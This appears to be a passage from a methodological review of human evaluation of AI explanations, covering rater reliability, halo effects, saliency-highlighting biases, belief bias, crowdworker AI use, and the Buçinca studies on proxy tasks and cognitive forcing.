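
A perfect model has an R² of 1, and guessing the average every time gives an R² of 0. A negative value means the model did worse than guessing the average. Suppose three explanations have ratings of 2, 3 and 4. Guessing the average, 3, every time gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. A model that predicts 4, 3 and 2 has squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, a total of 8, so its R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

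Most of the R² values were negative. Linear regression had an average R² of −1.253, which means its squared errors were more than twice as large as those from guessing the average. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best, with an average R² of −0.474.

Liedeker and colleagues describe predictions of satisfaction with the heart disease explanations as a representative case, but the random forest did unusually well there. It got a positive R² for 95 of the 127 combinations, with an average of 0.067 and a maximum of 0.331. The maximum also overstates how well the random forest predicts satisfaction, because the best of 127 noisy results is partly due to luck.

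Adding metrics beyond three or four made the predictions worse. Liedeker and colleagues treat this as a sign of structural limits in the metrics, but small samples would produce the same pattern. A dataset of 28 counterfactuals leaves about 22 for training, and a linear regression on seven metrics has to estimate eight coefficients from them. It will fit chance patterns in those 22 and then predict the other six poorly. The negative values therefore show that nobody could build a usable formula from this much data, though one might still exist.

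### Small samples and noisy ratings

With 28 items, a correlation must be at least 0.37 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Within a single dataset, the study had only about a one in three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and an 80% chance of detecting one of about 0.5. It may therefore have missed moderate correlations in the heart disease dataset. The significant correlations in the other two datasets are probably overestimates, since smaller estimates would not have been significant. Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably detect small or medium effects.

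Individual raters also agreed little with each other. Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the metric)

A computed metric has a reliability of 1. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.4, or 0.32. Taking 0.32 at face value would underrate the metric.

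However, the reliability that belongs in this formula is that of the averaged ratings, and averages are much steadier than individual answers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, uses the standard Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the gain. For k raters who each have reliability r:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Even if a single rater's reliability were only 0.1, the average of 24 raters would have a reliability of 0.73, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.43. The average's reliability would drop to 0.4 only if a single rater's were about 0.03.

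Noise in the ratings is therefore a poor explanation for the weakest results. To shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.1, the averaged ratings would need a reliability of 0.04, which is almost pure noise. The mushroom ratings must have been more reliable than that, because an observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability in size, apart from sampling luck. A correlation of −0.64 implies a reliability of at least 0.41.

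Some of the disagreement between raters may also reflect real differences between them. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 crowdworkers imagined that a bank had rejected their loan application and chose between two counterfactuals. They picked the one with better proximity in 64% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Their reasons showed that they disagreed about which changes were hard. One participant ranked asking for a smaller loan as the easiest of five changes, while another ranked it as the hardest.

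Choudhury and colleagues then interviewed 41 people twice. They used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found each type of change, and built a personal version of proximity that gave more weight to the harder changes. In the second interview, each participant saw new pairs in which one option scored better on ordinary proximity and the other scored better on the personal version. Participants chose the option with the better personal score 80% of the time. Adding more raters would make the average of such people's ratings more stable, but it would still describe few of them.

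This finding may also apply to heart disease and obesity, where some changes are much harder for a person to make than others. It applies less to mushrooms, where nobody has to change features such as smell.

High reliability doesn't show that a panel is rating the right thing either. Narayanan analysed 1,600 news summaries rated by both a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. Each panel's average ratings were reliable, at about 0.8 for coherence, but the correlation between the panels was below 0.08 on all four qualities they rated. The experts' ratings differed between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied with the source article and barely at all with the system. Expertise may not be the cause, because the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, saw each other's scores before a second round of rating. Still, a metric that fails to match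 a lay panel's ratings of heart disease explanations might match a cardiologist's.

### Five questions, perhaps one answer

The answers to Liedeker and colleagues' five questions were strongly correlated. A single component (a weighted combination of the five answers) accounted for 74.1% of their variance, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.88. The researchers conclude that the questions measure one coherent notion of explanation quality, which would justify combining the answers into an overall score.

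The same figures would appear if participants formed a general impression and repeated it five times, so alpha cannot separate the two accounts. Psychologists call this second possibility the halo effect, where a judgement about one quality influences judgements about others. Someone who finds a counterfactual annoying because it changes too much may also rate it as less plausible without thinking about plausibility.

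In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) tested whether showing people several criteria at once changes their ratings. Crowdworkers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on five criteria, such as coherence and writing style, with each task asking about either one criterion or all five. The average ratings hardly changed, but when workers saw the criteria together, their ratings of the same text varied less from one criterion to another. The variance fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles.

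The halo effect probably doesn't explain all of the fall in variance between criteria. Workers who saw all five criteria also used the ends of the scale less, and their ratings of different texts moved closer together, by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. But the variance between criteria fell more, by 37% and 28%, so showing the questions together does seem to make workers distinguish less between them.

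Liedeker and colleagues could run the same check by giving each new participant only one of the five questions. If the average answers still rose and fell together across the 85 counterfactuals, that would support their view of a single notion of quality. If not, the original ratings had a halo effect. Until someone does this, the study is best read as comparing seven metrics with one general impression. A metric such as completeness could accurately measure whether an explanation has enough detail and still fail to match the detail ratings, because those ratings mostly recorded how much participants liked the explanation.

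### Predicting satisfaction from other ratings

Human ratings predict satisfaction far better than the computed metrics do, but the halo effect makes this less impressive. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, partly to train language models to imitate the raters. They wrote 30 counterfactual scenarios based on the output of real methods and made some deliberately bad, for example by telling people to change their age. The scenarios' average satisfaction ratings ranged from 1.4 to 5.21 on a six-point scale. This range is much wider than in Liedeker and colleagues' study, which makes it easier to see what people care about.

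The follow-up study, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), analyzed answers from 196 participants who had each rated every scenario for satisfaction and seven other qualities. A linear regression predicting satisfaction from those seven qualities had an R² of about 0.76. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether the suggested changes are realistic) and trust (whether the participant believes the changes would work). One extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. Without these two predictors, R² fell to 0.58.

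Feasibility is a good candidate for what Liedeker and colleagues' seven metrics miss, since none of them measures it. People's loan choices in Choudhury and colleagues' study also suggest this.

Comparing 0.76 with the metrics' negative values is unfair, though, because Domnich and colleagues predicted each person's satisfaction from that person's other answers about the same scenario. Some participants generally rated high and others low, and this alone would make one answer predict another. A halo effect would strengthen the link. The questions also overlap. The satisfaction item was "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and the trust item asked whether the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. Anyone who doubts that the changes would work can hardly agree that the scenario explains how to get there.

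The regression did nearly as well on scenarios left out of the fitting, with an R² of 0.72, but the same 196 people had rated those too. A stricter test would have one group rate only feasibility and another rate only satisfaction, then check how well the first group's averages predict the second's. That way, neither a rater's tendency to give high scores nor one answer influencing another could inflate the result.

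Domnich and colleagues conclude that participants generally have a "holistic notion" of a good or poor explanation. In their factor analysis, feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness all loaded mainly on one factor. Understandability was largely separate, so participants did not simply give the same rating on every criterion.

Complexity also looked independent, and Domnich and colleagues infer that extra detail need not reduce satisfaction. But the complexity scale ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with the ideal at 0. Satisfied participants mostly chose answers near 0, while dissatisfied ones more often chose the extremes. This pattern barely shows up in a linear analysis because the two ends cancel out. Complexity might have been a useful predictor if the researchers had measured it as distance from 0.

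## Highlighted text: how rating habits and surface features distort judgements

Misjudgements are easier to detect with coloured words than with counterfactuals, for which nobody knows the correct rating. If a program shades each word by its importance, the shade shows how important the word was, so anything else that affects people's judgements of importance is probably a distortion. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found several such influences, including word length, although colour mattered far more than any of them.

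### Rating words by their colour

The researchers recruited 50 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw 150 short sentences from online reviews. Words were shaded a deeper red if they had supposedly mattered more to a model judging whether the review was positive. The worker then rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model.

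The researchers had actually drawn the colours at random for each worker, without using a model, so long words were no more likely to be dark than short ones. If long words still got higher ratings, the colours could not be the reason.

To separate the influences, they fitted an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, or GAMM, to the ratings. It assumes that each answer from 1 to 7 comes from a continuous sense of importance, and estimates the cut-offs at which people move from one answer to the next:

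sense of importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + rater's own level + noise

Each f is a curve that the model fits to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The full version also let raters differ in how strongly they responded to colour, and let features influence each other's effects. Five features besides the colour itself had significant effects:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell.
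- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings crept up over the course of the 150 sentences.
- A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were darker.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.

Participants' comments help to explain the last two. One participant counted four shades in a sentence and gave the third darkest a 3. Another gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Comparing shades within a sentence is not obviously a mistake, since participants had no fixed reference for the darkest red. The participant who marked down the full stop used their own judgement of its importance instead of the importance the program gave it.

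The German version of the study shows the size of some effects most clearly. In it, 25 people rated words for a program that supposedly checked facts. Neighbouring cut-offs were about 1.7 units apart on average, so dividing an effect by 1.7 converts it roughly into rating points. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, or a quarter of a point. Writing the whole word in capitals added 1.91 units, or about one point, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to more than two points.

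Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the test with sentences from Wikipedia. Only the effect of word length was significant in all four of these studies:

| Feature | English reviews, random colours | German sentences, random colours | English reviews, real importance scores | Wikipedia, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
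| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the series | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour relative to other words | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Jacovi and colleagues also found that the colour of neighbouring words affects how important a word seems. In "New York", a dark "New" can make "York" seem more important, while a dark but unrelated neighbour can make a word seem less important. When they used real importance scores, judgements shifted towards the colour of the word on the right instead of the left. Designers can expect neighbouring colours to affect judgements, but can't yet predict in which direction.

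### Bar charts and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the distortions. One replaced the colours with a bar of the same width above every word, so long words no longer got a bigger patch of colour.

The other changed the colours themselves. The fitted GAMM predicted how important each word would seem in its sentence and how important the same shade would seem in a fixed reference setting. The procedure lightened the word if the first prediction was higher and darkened it if the first was lower. Changing one word alters how the others compare with it, so the procedure went through each sentence many times.

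In a test with 60 new participants and real importance scores, each person saw 50 sentences in the original colours, 50 in corrected colours and 50 with bars. The bars removed the effect of word length, but people still judged each word relative to the others in the sentence. Ratings with bars were about 0.4 points lower overall.

The researchers credit the colour correction with removing the drift in ratings over time, but in this study that drift was not significant with the original colours either (p = 0.26), so there was little to remove. Sentence length, capital letters and emotional meaning also had significant effects on ratings with the corrected colours but not with the original ones, and word length still distorted the ratings.

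The reference setting may be part of the problem. It used an imaginary word of 24.6 letters, although the researchers had excluded words of 20 letters or more before fitting the GAMM. The correction therefore compared every word with a prediction for a word longer than any in the data used to fit the model. A designer who wants to show importance over text would do better to use bars.

### Lenient and strict raters

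The GAMM also estimated how high each of the 50 raters generally scored the sentences. It pulls these estimates towards the average unless the ratings support a real difference, and it hardly pulled them, which indicates that the raters differed. It detected no such differences between the 150 sentences after accounting for their measured features.

A rater default is the answer someone gives unless something persuades them otherwise, as when the HotpotQA participant defaulted to "incorrect". Experts have defaults too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and the most lenient and the strictest differed by 1.25 standard deviations, so their average would reflect a standard that none of them held.

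Rating habits affect some questions more than others. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent in two-week batches. The batch explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Reviewers differed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause was too long, but hardly at all on whether the video froze. Answers to "Does the explanation contain the answer?" should therefore vary less between raters than answers to "How helpful is the explanation?"

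A simple model shows how much damage defaults can do:

rating = system quality + rater default + noise

Suppose people's default ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point, and each system has its own five raters, as in the HotpotQA study. Defaults alone then give each system's average a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45 points, and the difference between two systems a standard error of √(0.45² + 0.45²), or about 0.63. Two equally good systems would therefore differ by more than 0.63 points about a third of the time. By comparison, most of the HotpotQA systems had average utility ratings within 0.2 points of each other.

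Asking each person more questions doesn't solve this. If the noise in a single rating also has a standard deviation of one point, asking five raters 25 questions each reduces its contribution to 0.09. The contribution from defaults stays at 0.45 because there are still only five people.

The usual solution is a crossed design, in which every rater judges every system. Suppose systems A and B both deserve a 5, but A's five raters are half a point generous on average and B's five are 0.3 points harsh. A gets 5.5 and B gets 4.7. If all ten people rate both systems, their rating habits raise both averages by the same 0.1 points, and the difference disappears. Noise and personal taste remain. For example, one rater may like long explanations and another may not.

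A fully crossed version of the HotpotQA study, with every participant rating all 15 systems, would have been impractical. At 25 questions per system, each person would have had to give 375 ratings, which would have taken almost seven hours at the study's average of 66 seconds per question. The researchers could instead have spread each person's 25 questions over all 15 systems without collecting more ratings, but nobody can fill in a usability questionnaire about a system after seeing one or two of its answers. People who see several systems also compare them. A mediocre explanation may look good straight after a useless one, and shuffling the order spreads that effect evenly across systems without removing it.

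Mixed-effects models such as the GAMM correct for raters' defaults by estimating them, but they need raters whose assignments overlap. If five people rated only system A, their high ratings could mean that A is good or that they are generous, and no statistical model can distinguish these explanations. A mixed-effects model is still worth using in that case because it gives a suitably wide margin of error. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater who works on every batch.

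The many-facet Rasch model is a related method from educational testing. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to ratings of hateful comments. For explanations, it would look like this:

log(probability of answer k / probability of answer k − 1) = explanation quality − question difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k

Two explanations with the same average rating can then get different quality estimates if one had stricter raters. The basic model assumes that a rater's strictness stays constant, which the drift over 150 sentences contradicts. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), extended versions allow for changes in strictness and for how people use the scale, but still assume that each rater is equally consistent across items and subjects. More general versions drop most such assumptions, though they commonly assume that the measured quality follows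 a bell curve.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested whether this affects comparisons of explanation methods. The study used programs that answer questions about a passage, and highlighted the ten words that one of two methods ranked as most important. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Integrated gradients add up that sensitivity along a path from a neutral reference input to the real text.

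In the first experiment, 123 crowdworkers predicted a program's answers. One program was good, and the other was deliberately poor, always picking the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. In the second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two programs side by side and chose the program they thought would perform better.

| Task | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients | No explanation |
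|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the good program's answers | 84% | 79% | 45% |
| Predict the poor program's answers | 58% | 69% | 16% |
| Choose the good program over the poor one | 95% | 89% | Not tested |
| Choose the good program over a middling one | 52% | 85% | Not tested |

With no explanation, people gave the correct answer to 48% of the poor program's questions but predicted the program's actual answer for only 16%. They saw its actual answer after every question but still didn't work out its rule, evidently because their own idea of the right answer interfered.

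González and colleagues argue that a good program hides differences between explanation methods, because people can predict its answers from their own knowledge. A researcher would have picked integrated gradients after testing only the good program, but plain gradients after testing only the poor one.

The reversal in the first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because each condition had only about ten people and some people are better at the task than others. If individual accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two groups of ten would have a standard error of about 7 points, so an 11-point gap could easily be luck. The researchers averaged the answers to each question before testing for significance, so their test didn't account for differences between people. The 33-point gap in the second experiment is much too big to be explained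 by such differences.

Even that gap may have a cause other than belief bias. Changing the program also changes the highlights, and integrated gradients may have produced confusing highlights for the middling program. In that condition, half of the comments on integrated gradients complained of irrelevant words, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. The highlights might have been faithful to the program even if they were irrelevant to the question. Fictional passages would be a cleaner test because participants would have no beliefs about the right answer.

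Both experiments in this study measured accuracy, and neither asked people which explanation method they preferred. Schuff and colleagues nevertheless cite the study in their HotpotQA paper as showing that belief bias affects that preference. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) did ask people to rank explanations and say why. In 135 comments, people pointed to a particular feature, such as a credit score or body mass index, which suggests that some look for the factors they would have used themselves. But 524 comments mentioned general properties, such as being brief or informative.

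### Agreement, the middle of the scale and order

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey methodologist Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10% in human surveys. Acquiescence could inflate ratings of explanations, because the statements people rate are usually positive, such as "the explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct". However, HotpotQA raters did not agree with everything, since they gave random facts low ratings.

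Mixing positive and negative statements limits how much a habit of agreeing distorts scores. The HotpotQA usability questionnaire had two of each, including "Using this system is a frustrating experience". Someone who strongly agreed with all four would give a score of 50 out of 100, instead of the 100 they would give if all four were positive. The habit then pulls scores towards the middle, which is better than inflating them but still makes good systems look worse.

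People also differ in how they use the scale. Some save 1 and 7 for extreme cases, and others choose them freely. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares AI models' survey answers with those of Europeans. To check for the effect of scale use, the researchers included a made-up model that always gives the middle answer. It has no opinions, so if it seems closer to one social group than another, the difference must come from how those groups use the scale. Anyone comparing how doctors and patients rate explanations could run the same check.

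A middle rating can also be ambiguous, since a 4 out of 7 for helpfulness might come from someone who found the explanation moderately helpful or from someone who couldn't tell. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a study that offers "don't know" as a separate option. Participants judge whether a human wrote each post only after rating all the posts for trustworthiness, so that suspicion of AI doesn't affect the earlier ratings.

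Order effects are easier to deal with. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people gave cautious ratings at first to leave room for more extreme sentences. In the German study, the rise levelled off about halfway through. Showing the items in a different order to each person stops the drift from favouring any one item, and adding practice items lets some of the drift happen before the real ratings begin. González and colleagues dropped each participant's first 15 answers because accuracy was still improving, but this removed almost half the data.

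### Inattentive and AI-assisted crowdworkers

Attention checks catch people who click without reading, but they can't correct the rating habits of careful people. Schuff and colleagues hid three trap sentences among the 150 and replaced one worker who failed all of them. The 50 workers whose ratings they kept had passed every trap, and their ratings still showed all the distortions.

The checks are less useful now that chatbots can pass most of them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as repeated copying and pasting. They flagged 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so requiring a high approval rate does little to screen out AI use.

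The Prolific figure comes from four people out of 50. Across all three Prolific versions of the survey, Xu and Malkin flagged five out of 150, or about 3%. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also describes AI use on Prolific as rare, based on a survey of 2,500 workers and the ChatGPT histories of 408. Earlier estimates range from 0% to 35%, partly because some studies chose tasks for which people are more likely to use AI.

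The problem is still serious for anyone who recruits on MTurk, which the coloured-word, belief-bias and HotpotQA studies all used. Schuff and colleagues published the coloured-word study before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can't explain its results, but repeating it on MTurk today might produce very different data. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers in surveys from after 2022 than in earlier ones.

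AI-assisted comments can look better than real ones. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to one open question had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. A researcher looking for rich feedback might give the suspected AI answers the most weight. But requests for drone operators to delete people's data appeared almost three times as often in the other answers, so a thematic analysis that included both groups would understate a common concern.

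None of the defences against participants using AI is complete. A third of the suspected AI users failed a comprehension question, but so did 9% of everyone else. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about combining data. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI worked at least as well as anything else. None of the 50 participants was flagged, down from four, though the drop could be chance.

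### Comparisons and reworded questions

Asking people which of two explanations is better avoids many of these habits. A strict rater and a lenient one can make the same choice, and neither can favour the middle or end of a scale. But a comparison doesn't show whether either explanation is good, and people can still choose the one that fits their beliefs. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) therefore combines rankings with six rating statements. The rankings show which advice the raters prefer overall, and the ratings help explain why.

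Comments can reveal that a question needs rewording. Asking how important people think a word was to the model leaves room for their own opinion, as it did for the participant who marked down the full stop. Asking "According to the colours, how important was this word?" would leave less room, and a key showing the lightest and darkest shades would give people a fixed reference. The new wording would also shift the measurement slightly, from what people believe about the model to how well they read the colours. To test whether the rewording helped, a researcher has to give the old and new versions to separate groups at the same time, because a later group may also have different defaults.

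## Judging fat in food: preferred explanations and better decisions

Asking people which of two explanations is better avoids many rating habits, but their answer can depend on what they were doing when they saw the explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with an AI that judged how fatty a meal was from a photograph. People who had to predict the AI's answers preferred one type of explanation, while people who used the AI to make their own decisions preferred the other. The people making their own decisions overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes with the type they preferred.

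Other researchers often cite the study as a reason not to judge explanations by ratings alone. It supports that warning, but its second experiment was small, and the proposed cause, mental effort, is still mostly a guess.

### Example plates and ingredient lists

The AI's task was to predict whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI instead of training a real model so they could control its mistakes. It was wrong on six of the 24 plates each participant saw.

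One type of explanation showed four other plates the AI classed as similar. The researchers call this inductive because the viewer has to draw a conclusion from particular cases. The other type listed the main ingredients the AI had detected. They call it deductive because it applies general facts about ingredients to the plate.

A careful viewer could spot the AI's mistakes with either type of explanation. In one case, the list named avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. In another, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a viewer could see by comparing the example plates with the photograph.

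Everyone who saw explanations had examples for 12 questions and ingredient lists for the other 12, in random order. A generous rater would therefore have raised the scores of both types. Each set of 12 questions included three of the AI's mistakes.

### Predicting the AI's answer

In the first experiment, 183 crowdworkers saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the work people would use the AI for.

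Participants predicted 64% of the AI's decisions correctly with either type of explanation. When the AI was wrong, they predicted its answer 40% of the time with examples and 41% with lists. But they trusted the AI slightly more with examples (3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.40) and found the lists a little more mentally demanding (2.94, compared with 2.79).

Participants predicted the AI's answers with 64% accuracy. They knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would be right. The reported averages imply that they predicted about 72% of the AI's correct answers. The explanations apparently helped them foresee some of its mistakes, but also led them to expect mistakes that it didn't make. The trust ratings, which were above the middle of the scale for both types of explanation, did not reveal this.

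### Deciding with the AI's help

In the second experiment, 102 new participants decided for themselves whether each plate was over the limit. Unlike those in the first experiment, they did not see the true fat content. Sixty-five saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

| | Example plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer (183 people)** | | |
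| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making their own decisions (65 people)** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The ratings from the simplified task did not match those from the real one. The difference of 25 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments if both groups had the same preferences. The experiments also differed in pay and in how often participants were asked about trust, but neither seems likely to reverse a preference.

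Participants in the first experiment were asked which AI they would rather use if they had to assess the fat content of food themselves. Most chose the one with examples, but most of the people who actually did the task chose the one with lists.

Ratings also didn't match performance in the real task. People trusted the AI more with ingredient lists and more often called it helpful, but they made better decisions with examples when the AI was wrong. A developer who went by these ratings would have picked ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Ratings from the simplified task would have led the developer to pick examples, but only by luck, because accuracy in that task didn't favour either type.

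The 15-point difference means the average participant overruled about 1.9 of the AI's three mistakes with examples and 1.4 with lists. Based on the reported test statistic, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26 points.

It also made little difference to overall accuracy, which was about 74% with examples and 73% with lists. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the questions, the averages in the table give:

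accuracy with examples = 0.78a + 0.63(1 − a)

accuracy with lists = 0.81a + 0.48(1 − a)

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.83. With a more accurate AI, the lists would lead to slightly better decisions overall, if the three-point difference when the AI was right is real (it was not statistically significant). The participants' preference for the lists would then be correct on average, although the lists would still be worse for catching mistakes. Which explanation is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

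Ratings did match performance when comparing explanations with no explanations. Participants who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). People with no AI got 46% right, which is worse than chance. But even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have done alone.

### The mental-effort account

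Buçinca and colleagues think people avoid hard thinking unless something makes them do it. In the first experiment, people had to read the explanations to predict the AI's answers, and they preferred the type that took less effort. In the second experiment, people could accept the AI's recommendation without reading the explanation. The researchers suspect that people found the lists too much work to check and followed the AI instead. They also suggest that an AI may seem more competent when its explanations take more thought.

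Good evidence supports the general premise that people prefer to avoid mental effort. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found this preference across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that limits on mental effort make people engage less with complex explanations.

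Buçinca and colleagues asked about mental effort only in the first experiment. They did not measure how hard people found the lists in the second experiment or whether people read them, so the evidence for the mental-effort account is a difference of 0.15 points from a different task.

A simpler explanation might be that the lists helped people more when they made their own decisions. Someone who can't tell whether a sauce contains cream learns something from a list that includes cream. That information was less useful in the first experiment, where the true fat content was already on the screen. Lists could then help more on most plates and still make mistakes harder to notice, because people have to identify the food to check a list but only have to compare pictures to check an example.

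Recording how long people look at each explanation would help decide between these accounts. If people barely glanced at the lists but still trusted the AI more, that would support the effort account.

### Eleven people thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students in their twenties, to do the second experiment's task in person while thinking aloud. Afterwards, they discussed how they thought each AI worked and which they preferred.

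Participants used the two types of explanation differently. With examples, one participant often made a judgement first and then used the AI's answer to confirm it. In one case, a participant guessed that a cake was more than 30% fat because of the cream cheese, then saw that the example plates supported this. With lists, participants tended to work through the ingredients before deciding. Another person looking at the same cake started from the AI's list of nuts, cream cheese and cake, and found it sensible. If many people in the second experiment also judged first when they had examples, this could help explain why they caught more mistakes with examples, since someone who already has an answer is more likely to notice that the AI's is different.

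Comments also showed why people trusted each type. One participant took the similar pictures as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up". Another reasoned that an AI that could recognise steak could probably judge its fat content better than they could. Recognising steak is poor evidence of that ability, but ratings on a five-point trust scale don't show whether people have good reasons for their trust. Mistakes reduced trust less when they seemed reasonable and more when they were inconsistent, such as when the AI recognised some desserts but missed another.

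Eight of the 11 participants who spoke aloud preferred the examples, although most people in the second experiment had preferred the lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that speaking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations and so behave like people in the first experiment.

If the 11 participants had shared the 65 crowdworkers' preferences, eight or more of them would have chosen the examples only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But they were also students, had a researcher present, and were interviewed at the end, and any of these could have caused the difference. Their decisions also don't match the second experiment. Participants found the AI's mistakes easier to identify with examples, yet agreed with those mistakes more often when they had examples. This mismatch may just be noise, since there were so few people.

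Research on thinking aloud only partly supports the researchers' suspicion. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that voicing one's thoughts doesn't change performance but having to explain them does. *Tell Us What You Really Think* also distinguishes between voicing thoughts and justifying them. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to voice their thoughts during the task, which should have had little effect, but then asked for reasons in the interview. The meta-analysis also looked only at performance, and preferences may be easier to change. According to *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of doctors' diagnoses, speaking in front of a researcher can also lead people to say what they think will sound good.

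A fairer test would randomly assign people from one pool to think aloud or stay silent, and give everyone the same questionnaire. Until someone runs that test, think-aloud studies are good evidence of how people can use an explanation, but weaker evidence of how often they would choose to.

The same caution applies to the most similar later study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), in which 26 people thought aloud while judging someone's income from a profile or someone's profession from a biography. Participants followed more of the AI's mistakes when the explanation showed which features mattered than when it showed two similar cases. One complained that highlighted words made them "think less". The similar cases made it easier for people to form their own view first, as one participant in the food study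 had done with the example plates.

The similar cases in Chen and colleagues' study came with their true answers, which gave participants extra information. The researchers also acknowledge that thinking aloud may have made participants more engaged, and they cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature explanations. Examples therefore don't always help people catch mistakes.

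### Making people think first

If people miss mistakes because they avoid effort, making them think should help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In their study, 199 crowdworkers tried to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, waiting 30 seconds, or making their own choice.

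When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing conditions followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw that choice immediately. The forcing groups found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for those who saw the AI's choice immediately. But people with no AI found it in 49%, so forcing removed only part of the harm done by bad advice.

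Forcing also didn't improve accuracy over all the questions, which was 57% with it and 56% without. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing found the ingredient slightly less often, in roughly 67% of cases instead of 72%, apparently because forcing made them doubt some of its good advice.

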